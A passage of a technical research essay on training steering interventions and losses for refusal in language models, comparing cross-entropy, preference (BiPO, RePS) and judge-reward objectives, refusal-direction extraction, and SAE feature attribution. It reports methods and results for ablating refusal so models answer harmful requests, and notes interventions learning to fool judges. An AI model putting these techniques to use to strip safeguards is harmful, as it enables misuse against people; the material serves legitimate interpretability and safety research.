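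One possible reason is that a 30-token target ends long before the reasoning does, so the loss contains no information about the final answer. Longer targets would require more computation. Winninger estimates that the optimisation takes about $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, or hours on a laptop's graphics processor, while the classifier method takes seconds. The comparison relies on judge models, though, and Winninger warns that changing a judge's instructions can change its scores.

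### How cross-entropy penalises a valid refusal

Suppose the target refusal is "I can't help with that", and treat each word as one token. Intervention A makes the model refuse every time, but 97% of its replies begin with "Sorry" and only 2% with "I". Intervention B makes the model begin with "I" 60% of the time, in which case it always refuses. In the other 40% it answers the request. Under both interventions, once the earlier target words are in place, the model gives each of the remaining four a probability of 0.9. The total cross-entropy over the five words is

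$$\text{A: } -\ln 0.02 - 4\ln 0.9 = 4.33 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } -\ln 0.6 - 4\ln 0.9 = 0.93$$

So the loss for B is less than a quarter of the loss for A, although A produces a refusal every time and B only 60% of the time.

At any position, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $p_v - 1$ if $v$ is the target and $p_v$ otherwise, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for $v$. Under A, the derivative at the first position is −0.98 for "I" and 0.97 for "Sorry", so a gradient step mostly moves probability from "Sorry" to "I", which is another way of refusing.

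How much this matters depends on how much the wording varies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusals by 16 models. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models mostly gave bare refusals, while most of the others expressed a negative stance in 55 to 91% of theirs. Qwen models left the refusal implicit in 22 to 34% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced alternative content in 67% of cases. A target written in one of these models' styles would fit another model poorly, which supports the decision to let each model write its own targets.

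Interventions can also change the style of a refusal without stopping the model from refusing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated one component of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B and had a judge model sort the replies to 20 harmful prompts. Formal first-person refusals fell from 100% to 75%, while 15% of replies deflected the request and 10% fitted neither category. A cross-entropy loss on "I cannot" would count the deflections as failures to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise reports that its directions differ most in how the model refuses and less in whether it refuses.

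RDO is partly protected because it trains few parameters. A single direction has a few thousand entries and has to work for more than a thousand prompts, so it can't store a separate wording for each, though it can still learn an opening that most of the targets share. The risk is greater for a flexible feature map with many more parameters.

### Losses on pairs of responses

A preference loss uses two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and rewards a widening gap between their probabilities. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced a version for steering vectors called bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Let $y^+$ be the response with the behaviour, $y^-$ the one without it, and $p_{v}$ the model with the vector $v$ added at one layer. The loss is

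$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left( d\,\beta \left( \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y^- \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)} \right)\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. Training sets the sign $d$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so that subtracting the vector produces the opposite behaviour. A zero vector gives a loss of 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, a vector that raises the log-probability of $y^+$ by 10 and lowers that of $y^-$ by 10 gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.127$.

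This loss penalises alternative wordings less. Suppose $y^+$ starts with "I" and $y^-$ with "Sure". At the first position, both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so $\log p(\text{I}) - \log p(\text{Sure})$ is the difference between the two logits. That difference doesn't include the logit for "Sorry", so the loss no longer pushes it down. The loss doesn't push it up either, so it doesn't directly train the vector to favour "Sorry", which also begins a refusal. After the first difference between the two responses, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, so the denominators no longer cancel.

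In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models to score responses that agree with a statement above responses that disagree. One score was the scaled log-ratio $\beta \log (p_\theta / p)$ from the BiPO formula, with the model's weights $\theta$ in place of the vector. The other was a linear function of the model's last-layer activation at the end of the response. Both used the same data and starting models, and both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the activation-based score still ranked every pair correctly, but the probability-based score ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

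A result so far below chance means that training reversed the ranking. Razin and colleagues explain mathematically how this happens. If two different tokens are both plausible in similar contexts, as synonyms are, raising the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. Training on a chosen response can therefore reduce the score of another response that means the same thing.

This is the best evidence that losses on response probabilities can teach wording instead of behaviour, but it comes from an extreme case with four hand-written responses on each side. On ordinary chat data, the activation-based scores also lost accuracy when the wording changed. The probability-based scores did as well as the activation-based ones, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The experiments also trained whole models to rank text, rather than small interventions to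 generate it.

### Results of preference training

Cao and colleagues reported a large effect on refusal. Adding their vector raised the share of malicious questions that Llama-2 7B answered helpfully from 0% to 73%, whereas two vectors computed from average activations left it at 0%. Subtracting their vector lowered the success rate of an adversarial attack from 16% to 0%. The two average-based vectors were weak baselines, however. One came from multiple-choice questions with an answer letter attached, and Cao and colleagues observed that the model often contradicted the attached answer when it wrote freely. Arditi and colleagues had much more success on the same model by averaging activations over harmful and harmless requests.

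Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, found BiPO much less effective on a broader task. They trained models to work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into replies on other subjects. In their view, BiPO's comparison with the original model holds training back, because the original model finds such replies very unlikely. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the ratios. For a reply $y^c$ with the concept and a reply $y$ without it, it uses

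$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p_{\Phi}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\Phi}(y \mid x), \qquad \beta^+ = \max\!\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

where $p_\Phi$ is the model under the intervention and $|y|$ is the length of the reply in tokens. The original model now serves only to set a weight. If it gives $y$ a log-probability of −60 and $y^c$ one of −100, then $\beta^+$ is 40, and the unlikely reply counts forty times as much. A matching term $\Delta^-$ rewards the ordinary reply when the intervention removes the concept's direction. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$.

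A judge model gave each reply a single score from 0 to 2 for how well it used the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The table gives results for steering vectors at one layer, with prompting for comparison. The figures for the difference in means come from earlier work on the same benchmark.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
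|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

Plain cross-entropy scored at least twice as high as the difference in means in every comparison. RePS added a smaller gain, which was close to zero on the 12B model. So output losses can train interventions on features that aren't tied to a fixed word. But many of these concepts have a recognisable vocabulary, which makes them easier targets than formality or refusal. The training also needed 72 pairs of replies for each concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote the replies that contained the concept.

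*Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) tested RePS on refusal, scoring from 0 to 100 how well each method induced and suppressed it. On Llama 3.1 8B, RePS scored 100 for inducing refusal and 80 for suppressing it, while the difference in means scored 99 and 16. On the 70B model, RePS scored 75 for suppression and the difference in means scored 6. The low suppression scores for the difference in means are hard to reconcile with the results on RDO, where ablating it worked about as well as ablating a trained direction. The way each experiment applied the vector may explain part of the gap. RePS also lowered TruthfulQA by 2.93 points on Phi-3.5-mini, about twice as much as the difference in means did.

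Researchers have also used preference losses for traits closer to style. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses BiPO to train vectors that make Llama 3.1 models more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. No single token marks that trait, so pairs of complete responses had to define it.

Even a steering vector that works may not be worth training. Kurzeja and a coauthor at Google DeepMind used a closely related method on Gemini 1.5 and raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10%. A newer version of the model responded better to prompting, so the vectors no longer beat that simpler approach, and the project ended. This result is disappointing for steering vectors, but it doesn't show that defining the loss on the output was a mistake.

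### A judge's score as reward

Reinforcement learning removes the need for target responses. The model writes a response under the current intervention, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If $R(x,y)$ is the score and $\theta$ the intervention's parameters, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

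The constant $b$, often the average score, reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. If $R$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the refusal rate $\rho(\theta)$ from the argument against token losses. Refusals that open with "Sorry" and "I can't" get the same reward, and a response that opens with an apology but then answers the request gets 0. The judge scores the whole response, so the 30-token limit no longer applies.

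Gradients estimated from scores of sampled responses are noisy. Suppose the goal is compliance and the model complies with 1% of harmful requests when training starts. A batch of 16 responses will contain no compliant answer 85% of the time ($0.99^{16} = 0.85$). With a yes-or-no reward, all 16 scores are then equal, and subtracting their average leaves a gradient of zero. A graded score helps only if it separates partial successes from complete failures, but StrongREJECT gives zero to both refusals and incoherent answers.

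Sampling whole responses also takes more computation. Generating 16 responses of 512 tokens for each of 16 prompts requires about 131,000 tokens per update, whereas an RDO batch of 16 examples has about 1,400 target positions.

A judge's mistakes add some error to an evaluation, but in training the intervention can learn to produce responses that the judge misgrades. Winninger gives the example of a reply that agrees to explain how to make a weapon but names a harmless main ingredient, and asks how a judge should grade it. Judges seem to depend less on surface wording than response probabilities do. Razin and colleagues tested a simple judge, a language model prompted to say whether a response is good, with the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about activation-based scores also held for this judge.

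Wollschläger and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning with a judge to find more varied refusal directions, but they did not try it. None of the refusal experiments above trains an intervention this way, although a comparison for LinEAS, a method for steering style, includes a reinforcement-learning baseline. A judge's reward is defined in a way that matches refusal better than any fixed target does, but there are no measured results yet for training refusal interventions with it.

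### How much of the claim survives

Output-based objectives can work. RDO removes refusal about as well as the difference in means and does less damage. For many concepts, losses on whole responses also give better steering than average activations do.

An output loss needs target responses, pairs or a judge to show what the behaviour looks like in text, whereas Kim's loss needs only prompts on which the model already behaves in the two ways. This helps when examples are hard to write, as they are for a model that always refuses. Training on target responses also risks teaching the model their wording, though Labunets's results suggest that a loss on the refusal direction may have the same problem.

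Kim does not report training the same feature map on RDO's target responses, so it remains unclear whether a loss on activations also produces a better intervention.

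## Choosing what to read inside the model

A loss on activations needs a direction to measure and sites to measure it at, and researchers usually derive both from contrast sets. Kim uses 2,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset, which the model answers, and 2,000 harmful prompts from the safety benchmark SALAD-Bench, which it refuses. At each site downstream of the intervention, Kim takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations as the direction, and keeps the site if projections onto that direction separate the sets well. Training then pushes the projections at the kept sites towards their average on the answered prompts. Because no step defines refusal, the loss measures whatever distinguishes the two sets, and they differ in harmfulness and source as well as in how the model responds.

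### When harm and refusal go together

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, one for harm and one for refusal.

| Prompt | Harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, answered | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, refused | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, answered | 1 | 0 |

Kim's sets correspond to the first two rows. Their difference is (1, 1), which points midway between the harm axis and the refusal axis. Kim subtracts in the opposite order because the target is compliance, but this only flips the sign. Projections onto harm alone, refusal alone or the mixture all separate the two rows perfectly, so you can't tell from good separation which of the three you have found. A loss on the mixture falls both when the model moves towards answering and when it represents the request as less harmful.

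Adding the last two rows solves the problem. The average refused prompt is then (0.5, 1) and the average answered prompt is (0.5, 0), so their difference is (0, 1), which is refusal alone. Sorting the same four prompts by harmfulness instead gives (1, 0). But the groups have to be balanced. If 90% of the refused prompts are harmful and 90% of the answered ones are harmless, the difference is (0.8, 1) and most of the harm component returns. Averaging each of the four combinations of harmfulness and refusal separately before combining them avoids this.

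A simpler design holds harm constant. *ALTSTEER* (2026) subtracts the average for harmful prompts that the model answers from the average for harmful prompts that it refuses, which is (1, 1) minus (1, 0) in the table. But *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses the older contrast, computing its refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

One reason is that the extra groups are hard to fill. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that their models refused almost every prompt in two standard harmful sets. To find harmful prompts that the models answered, they also used SORRY-Bench, a wider benchmark with some categories that models often fail to refuse. Their refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, which puts alarming words into innocent questions. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain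 how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. Prompts chosen this way differ from the others in topic and wording, so using them can introduce new confounds.

Labelling errors can also distort the direction. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 responses from a reasoning model by hand and found that matching stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. Random errors would shorten the difference in means without changing its direction. But phrase matching misses refusals with unusual wording, so the "refused" set is full of stock openings, which the direction may partly encode.

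### Means, classifiers and subspaces

Even with the same prompts, different extractors can give different directions. A difference in means ignores how much each coordinate varies within a set. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, corrects for this variation by multiplying by the inverse of the within-set covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Suppose the means of the two sets differ by 2 along a topic coordinate and by 1 along a refusal coordinate, and the variance within each set is 16 for topic and 1 for refusal. The difference in means is (2, 1), which lies mostly along topic, but the classifier's direction is (0.125, 1), which lies mostly along refusal because topic varies too much within each set to separate them reliably.

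In Kazei's experiment on factual questions, the difference in means between 147 refused questions and 402 wrongly answered ones lay at 63° to the direction of a linear classifier near the output of Qwen3-1.7B. All the refused questions, but only 246 of the wrongly answered ones, were about events after the model's training data ended. The difference in means included this difference in subject and date, while the classifier's direction was more specific to how refusals are worded.

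A classifier trained on activations may still be relying only on information in the question. Kazei therefore compared it with classifiers trained only on features of the prompt, such as its words, length and domain. Using activations improved accuracy over the best of these by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. The gain on Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Few studies of refusal directions include such a baseline, although it takes little compute.

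If harm and refusal always occur together in the contrast sets, neither extractor can separate the two. A classifier will rely more on whichever coordinate varies less within the sets, and that may be harm.

Some methods extract several directions at once. Winninger fits a flexible classifier $f$ to activations from harmful and harmless prompts and averages the outer products of its gradients:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

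The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions along which the classifier's output changes most. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a cone of mixtures $\sum_i \lambda_i b_i$, with directions $b_i$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, in which every mixture has to control refusal.

Winninger's classifier has no such requirement. Its training prompts come in pairs with similar topics and sentence structure, such as a request for a plan to break into a government database and a request for a plan to secure it. This controls for topic, but harm and refusal still change together. When Winninger added the resulting directions to the activations of Qwen 3 8B on harmless prompts, the first induced refusal. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, and the third and fourth had no clear effect. A subspace that helps remove refusal can therefore contain directions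 that don't induce it, so a loss that reads all of them may measure more than refusal.

### Layers and positions

The same two sets of prompts can also give different directions at different token positions. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Both positions can draw on the full instruction through attention, but leaving out the formatting tokens reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B.

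At each position they averaged the activations for refused harmful prompts and, separately, for answered harmless ones. They then compared the other two groups, answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones, with these averages to see which each resembled more. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the prompt was harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered mostly resembled refused harmful ones, and harmless prompts that it refused resembled answered harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 only in later layers.

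The difference in means at the end of the instruction gives a candidate direction for harmfulness, and the difference at the end of the prompt gives a candidate direction for refusal. Adding either can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. A rise in refusals is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents refusal, because the model may be refusing because it now represents the request as harmful.

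To separate the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The answer for a harmless request is normally "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

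This is good evidence that the directions have different effects, but the comparison isn't perfectly even. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had little effect there, so they added it to every token, including those of the question. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may simply make that word more likely. Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. That figure is weaker evidence, because a model might store the same information along different directions at different positions.

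A loss on harmfulness scores computed from a model's activations can miss a large change in refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed.

If a model reasons before it answers, the tokens of its written reasoning are also possible places to read activations. Yang and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt carry only part of such a model's refusal signal, because the written reasoning can recreate the signal.

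### AUC as a filter for sites

Kim keeps a site only if its AUC exceeds a threshold. AUC is another name for the AUROC used above to judge "I can't", here applied to projections. Suppose the projections at a site are 5, 7 and 9 on three answered prompts and 2, 4 and 6 on three refused ones. The answered prompt has the higher projection in eight of the nine possible pairs of an answered and a refused prompt (all except 5 against 6), so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 1 means that the two sets of projections don't overlap.

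AUC depends only on the order of the projections, so one can compare it across layers even though activations tend to differ in size from layer to layer. But it doesn't measure how far apart the sets are, since multiplying every projection by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, instead chose a layer by the gap between average projections, which reflects distance but also grows with the general size of the activations.

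On Kim's sets, a high AUC doesn't show whether a site is a harm site or a refusal site. The four groups in the table allow a partial check. Sorting them by refusal and counting ties as half gives an AUC of 1 for the refusal axis, 0.5 for the harm axis and 0.875 for the mixture. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore accept the mixture even with balanced groups.

The filter can also be too lenient because Kim computes the directions and selects the sites from the same prompts. If activations were 4,096 independent noise values, with no real difference between two sets of 2,000 prompts, the difference in means would still pick up chance differences, and its AUC on those same prompts would be about 0.92. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. If they varied equally along 100 directions, the AUC would be about 0.59, so the true inflation may be small. Computing AUC on held-out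 prompts would remove it.

Testing on held-out prompts from the same two datasets doesn't rule out that a classifier relies on differences in vocabulary. Maskey and colleagues trained a classifier to tell refusals of harmful requests from refusals of harmless ones, and it was highly accurate from the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest it may have relied on surface differences, since the two groups came from different datasets. Kim's sets also come from different datasets, so a high AUC in an early layer could reflect word choice.

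### Several kinds of refusal

Refusal appears as a single axis in the table so far, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* distinguishes 11 categories, including declining to help with crime, lacking a needed capability and finding a request incomplete. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

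Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. In a test on 50 prompts from each of the four groups in the table, refusal of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as the researchers increased the strength. Removing a direction was more selective. Ablating the one from safety prompts nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal more broadly. The choice of prompts therefore matters more for a loss meant to remove refusal than for one meant to induce it.

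Maskey and colleagues compared two directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The first is the average for refused harmful prompts minus the average for answered harmless prompts. The second is the average for refused harmless prompts minus that same average. The cosine similarity between them was 0.41 at layer 17, and they conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different geometry. But the first direction also includes a difference in harmfulness, so the two would differ even if there were only one refusal axis. In the table they are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. This would fall to 0.41 if the harm component were about 2.2 times as long as the refusal component. The low similarity may therefore partly reflect the confound between harmfulness and refusal.

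Other results from Maskey and colleagues are harder to explain this way. The harmless prompts asked for tasks such as translation or sentiment analysis of alarming text, and the direction for refusing them varied from task to task. Activations also grouped much more clearly by task than by whether the model refused. Ablating the direction derived from harmful prompts reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced mistaken refusals, so a loss based on that direction would be poorly suited to correcting mistaken refusals.

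*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has the most carefully matched prompts. Each of its 213 sets contains four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. One asks about something fictional or unverifiable, which the model should decline for lack of knowledge. Another makes a comparable request that the model should decline for safety. The other two are controls, which minimally edit these prompts to make them answerable. The researchers kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended.

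For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the refused prompt and its control. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed best, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety therefore largely share a direction, a question Kazei had left open.

The design also helps avoid the central confound, because the knowledge direction contrasts two kinds of prompt that are both meant to be harmless. Harm is therefore unlikely to explain what this direction shares with the safety direction, which makes the shared part a better candidate for refusal than the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The shared part could still include something else, such as a general representation of requests as problematic.

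The overlap was partial. A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. A loss built from contrast sets for one kind of refusal may therefore not work for another.

### When a simple direction is good enough

Despite these problems, the ordinary difference in means often changes behaviour. It removed refusal from many of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Maskey and colleagues used it to cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and the model refused no ordinary harmless prompts before or after. A direction that mixes harm and refusal can still control behaviour effectively if the model uses both.

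In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from questions with two possible answers. Steering was more reliable when the positive and negative activations were better separated along the difference in means, and when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions. For example, if two examples give (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), their average describes both well, but if they give (1, 0) and (0, 1), it describes neither. Braun also compared seven ways of formatting the training prompts, which produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour but performed about equally well.

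These findings give some support to a filter such as Kim's, but they are correlations across behaviours. Also, the two sides of each contrast in Braun's data share the same questions, so topic is much less likely to explain their separation than it is to explain the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Within a single behaviour, how well a direction separates examples can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Kazei fitted a second classifier to the activations just before the final normalisation step. It separated refusals from wrong answers as accurately as the original, but adding its direction had only half the effect on the output. Some researchers therefore select directions by their effect on behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) follows Arditi and colleagues in scoring each candidate by its effects on held-out prompts. This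 rules out directions with no influence on refusal, but not a harmfulness direction that influences it indirectly. Kim could apply a similar test to each site before including it in the loss, though this would require many more runs of the model.

### Author and topic

Topic can confound style just as harm can confound refusal. If all the formal texts in a contrast set are legal letters and all the informal ones are messages about football, the difference in means will reflect topic as well as formality. Researchers who work on identifying authors call this the content confound or topic confusion. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) notes that a model trained to recognise authors may learn their topics instead of their style.

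*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) measures how much topic can contribute to a classifier's accuracy at identifying authors. The classifier named the correct author for 53.2% of real abstracts. The researchers then had a model write abstracts from the same outlines in a neutral style, and the classifier still named the original author for 31.0%. More than half of its accuracy could therefore have come from content alone. When the researchers varied the content and asked models to keep an author's style, accuracy fell to chance or below. Either the classifier couldn't recognise the style on new topics or the models couldn't reproduce it.

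One remedy is to choose training texts in which topic is a misleading clue to authorship. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a method from an earlier paper, *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, which uses two texts by one author from different conversations and a third by another author from the same conversation as the first. A model trained to match the two texts by the same author does badly if it relies on topic. For refusal, harmful prompts that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses serve the same purpose.

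Another remedy is to rewrite a text so that only its style changes. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) have a model paraphrase a sample of an author's writing with the opposite value of one feature, for example literal instead of figurative. They do this for seven features, including tone, sentence structure and perspective, and compute a difference in activations for each. Tone and vocabulary were fairly easy to change on their own, but attempts to change structure or perspective tended to alter other features too.

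The resulting directions had a large common part and smaller parts specific to each feature. Tran and colleagues interpret the common part as the author's overall style. It might have a simpler source. A model wrote all the contrasting paraphrases, so any quirks in its writing would appear in every difference. Paraphrases by the same model, with no instruction to change the style, would help distinguish these explanations. Combining the directions improved measured style over using a single direction on two of three benchmarks, for both models tested.

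Paraphrasing also depends on changing style without changing content. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) calls it an open question whether this is possible. A writer's choice of examples, for instance, is part of both style and content. For refusal, one can collect all four groups of prompts, but for some features of style, some of the equivalent groups may not exist.

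## A hinge loss on downstream projections

For a given direction and site, the simplest loss on activations is the projection onto that direction. If $\hat{r}$ is a refusal direction and $h$ the activation at the site, an intervention that lowers $\hat{r}^\top h$ should make refusal less likely. Kim's loss sums such terms over many sites. Work on single projections had already shown that a projection can be changed in several ways, some of which have little to do with refusal.

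### The gradient of a single projection

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the researchers took the gradient of such a projection in Gemma-2-2b-it, from layer 15 at the last prompt token back to layer 5 at each prompt token $i$:

$$g_i = \nabla_{h_i^{(5)}}\big(\hat{r}^\top h_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\big)$$

They call this the refusal gradient. To interpret it, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors $d_j$ from a dictionary of thousands. These vectors are called SAE features because many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers ranked the features by $\sum_i g_i^\top d_j$, which is high if the refusal projection would rise steeply as the feature is added at layer 5.

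The three test prompts were harmless requests, written to be close to the boundary between answering and refusing. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. For a question about testing a new bacterium, a top feature concerned infectious disease, and for one about getting a client to pay, a top feature concerned scams. Adding such a feature to the prompt tokens made Gemma refuse in nearly every example, usually for a reason that matched the feature; with the scam feature, for instance, it declined to explain how to scam people.

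These features represent kinds of harm, and refusal results from them. So even a projection onto a pure refusal direction could fall because the model represents the request as less harmful.

The evidence is preliminary. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the prompts by hand. A commenter on the post also pointed out that a model may commit to refusing before it produces a reason, so the matching reasons are weaker evidence than the gradient.

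A gradient is also reliable only for small changes. When the researchers added the top features with increasing strength, the refusal projection peaked at a coefficient of roughly 10 to 30. They suspect that the projection is already saturated on prompts the model refuses, which would leave little gradient. This could be a problem for training an intervention to remove refusal, since that training starts from those prompts.

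Several features can also contribute to the projection at its own site. Kazei used an SAE with 32,768 features to decompose the direction for declining factual questions into features for hedging about time, official language, polite phrasing, the first person, apology and the standard opening. Only the last of these writes the opening token, which carries the causal effect. Changing one of the others would move the projection without necessarily changing how the reply begins.

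Measuring at one position can also miss features that are active at others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applies its SAEs at the position where the model commits to a response, and acknowledges that this leaves out features that respond to the request earlier. Adding up projections over many sites, as Kim does, covers more of the computation.

### Token attribution with help from the refusal direction

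Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the SAE features that cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They began with a measure based on the first output token:

$$m = P(c) - P(\text{I})$$

Here $c$ is the first token of a reply that complies, such as "Here", and "I" stands for the start of a refusal. To find out how much a feature matters, one can run the model on a harmful prompt, replace the feature's value with its value from a run in which the model complies, and see how $m$ changes. With tens of thousands of features per layer, separate runs would take too long. Attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients instead:

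$$\text{effect}_j \approx \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{n}\right)\big(a_j^{\text{comply}} - a_j^{\text{refuse}}\big)$$

The value $a_j$ is the feature's strength, and the average covers $N = 10$ points between the two runs. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 when the model refuses and 1 when it complies, and the average gradient is −0.05. The estimated effect is $(-0.05)(1 - 5) = 0.2$, so changing the strength from 5 to 1 should raise $m$ by 0.2.

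Yeo and colleagues call $m$ "merely a proxy loss" because a single token can't accurately identify refusal. On Gemma, selecting features by $m$ alone often turned up ones for creativity or programming syntax. They therefore also used the difference-in-means refusal direction. They ablated it to produce the complying run, and they kept only the ten features in each layer whose vectors were most similar to it. They then ranked the remaining features by their estimated effect on $m$ and kept the top 20.

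The researchers tested the selected features by multiplying the features' strengths by a negative number and having a classifier judge the replies to 300 harmful prompts. The combined method reduced refusal effectively in both models. Selecting features only by their similarity to the refusal direction worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, and selecting them only by the token measure generally did poorly. The side effects were mostly small. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.2% to 60.1%. However, Llama lost 4.1 percentage points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.6 when the researchers ablated the refusal direction.

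Yeo and colleagues selected and tested the features on the same prompts because they wanted to explain refusal on those prompts rather than to generalise. They also did not try replacing $m$ with the projection while keeping every feature as a candidate. Their results therefore show that a refusal direction can make a failing token measure work, but not how well the projection would work by itself. *CRaFT* (2026) has since used the two-step selection as a baseline, though it ablates the chosen features instead of making them negative.

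A second experiment by Yeo and colleagues supports the pathway from harm features to refusal features. They selected features for seven categories of harmful request, treating those common to every category as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Forcing the harm features to negative values lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of features 100 times as large lowered it by 5% and 19%. The probability of "I" also fell by 0.71 and 0.37, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets. A loss that measures refusal downstream can therefore fall substantially when an intervention suppresses harm features upstream.

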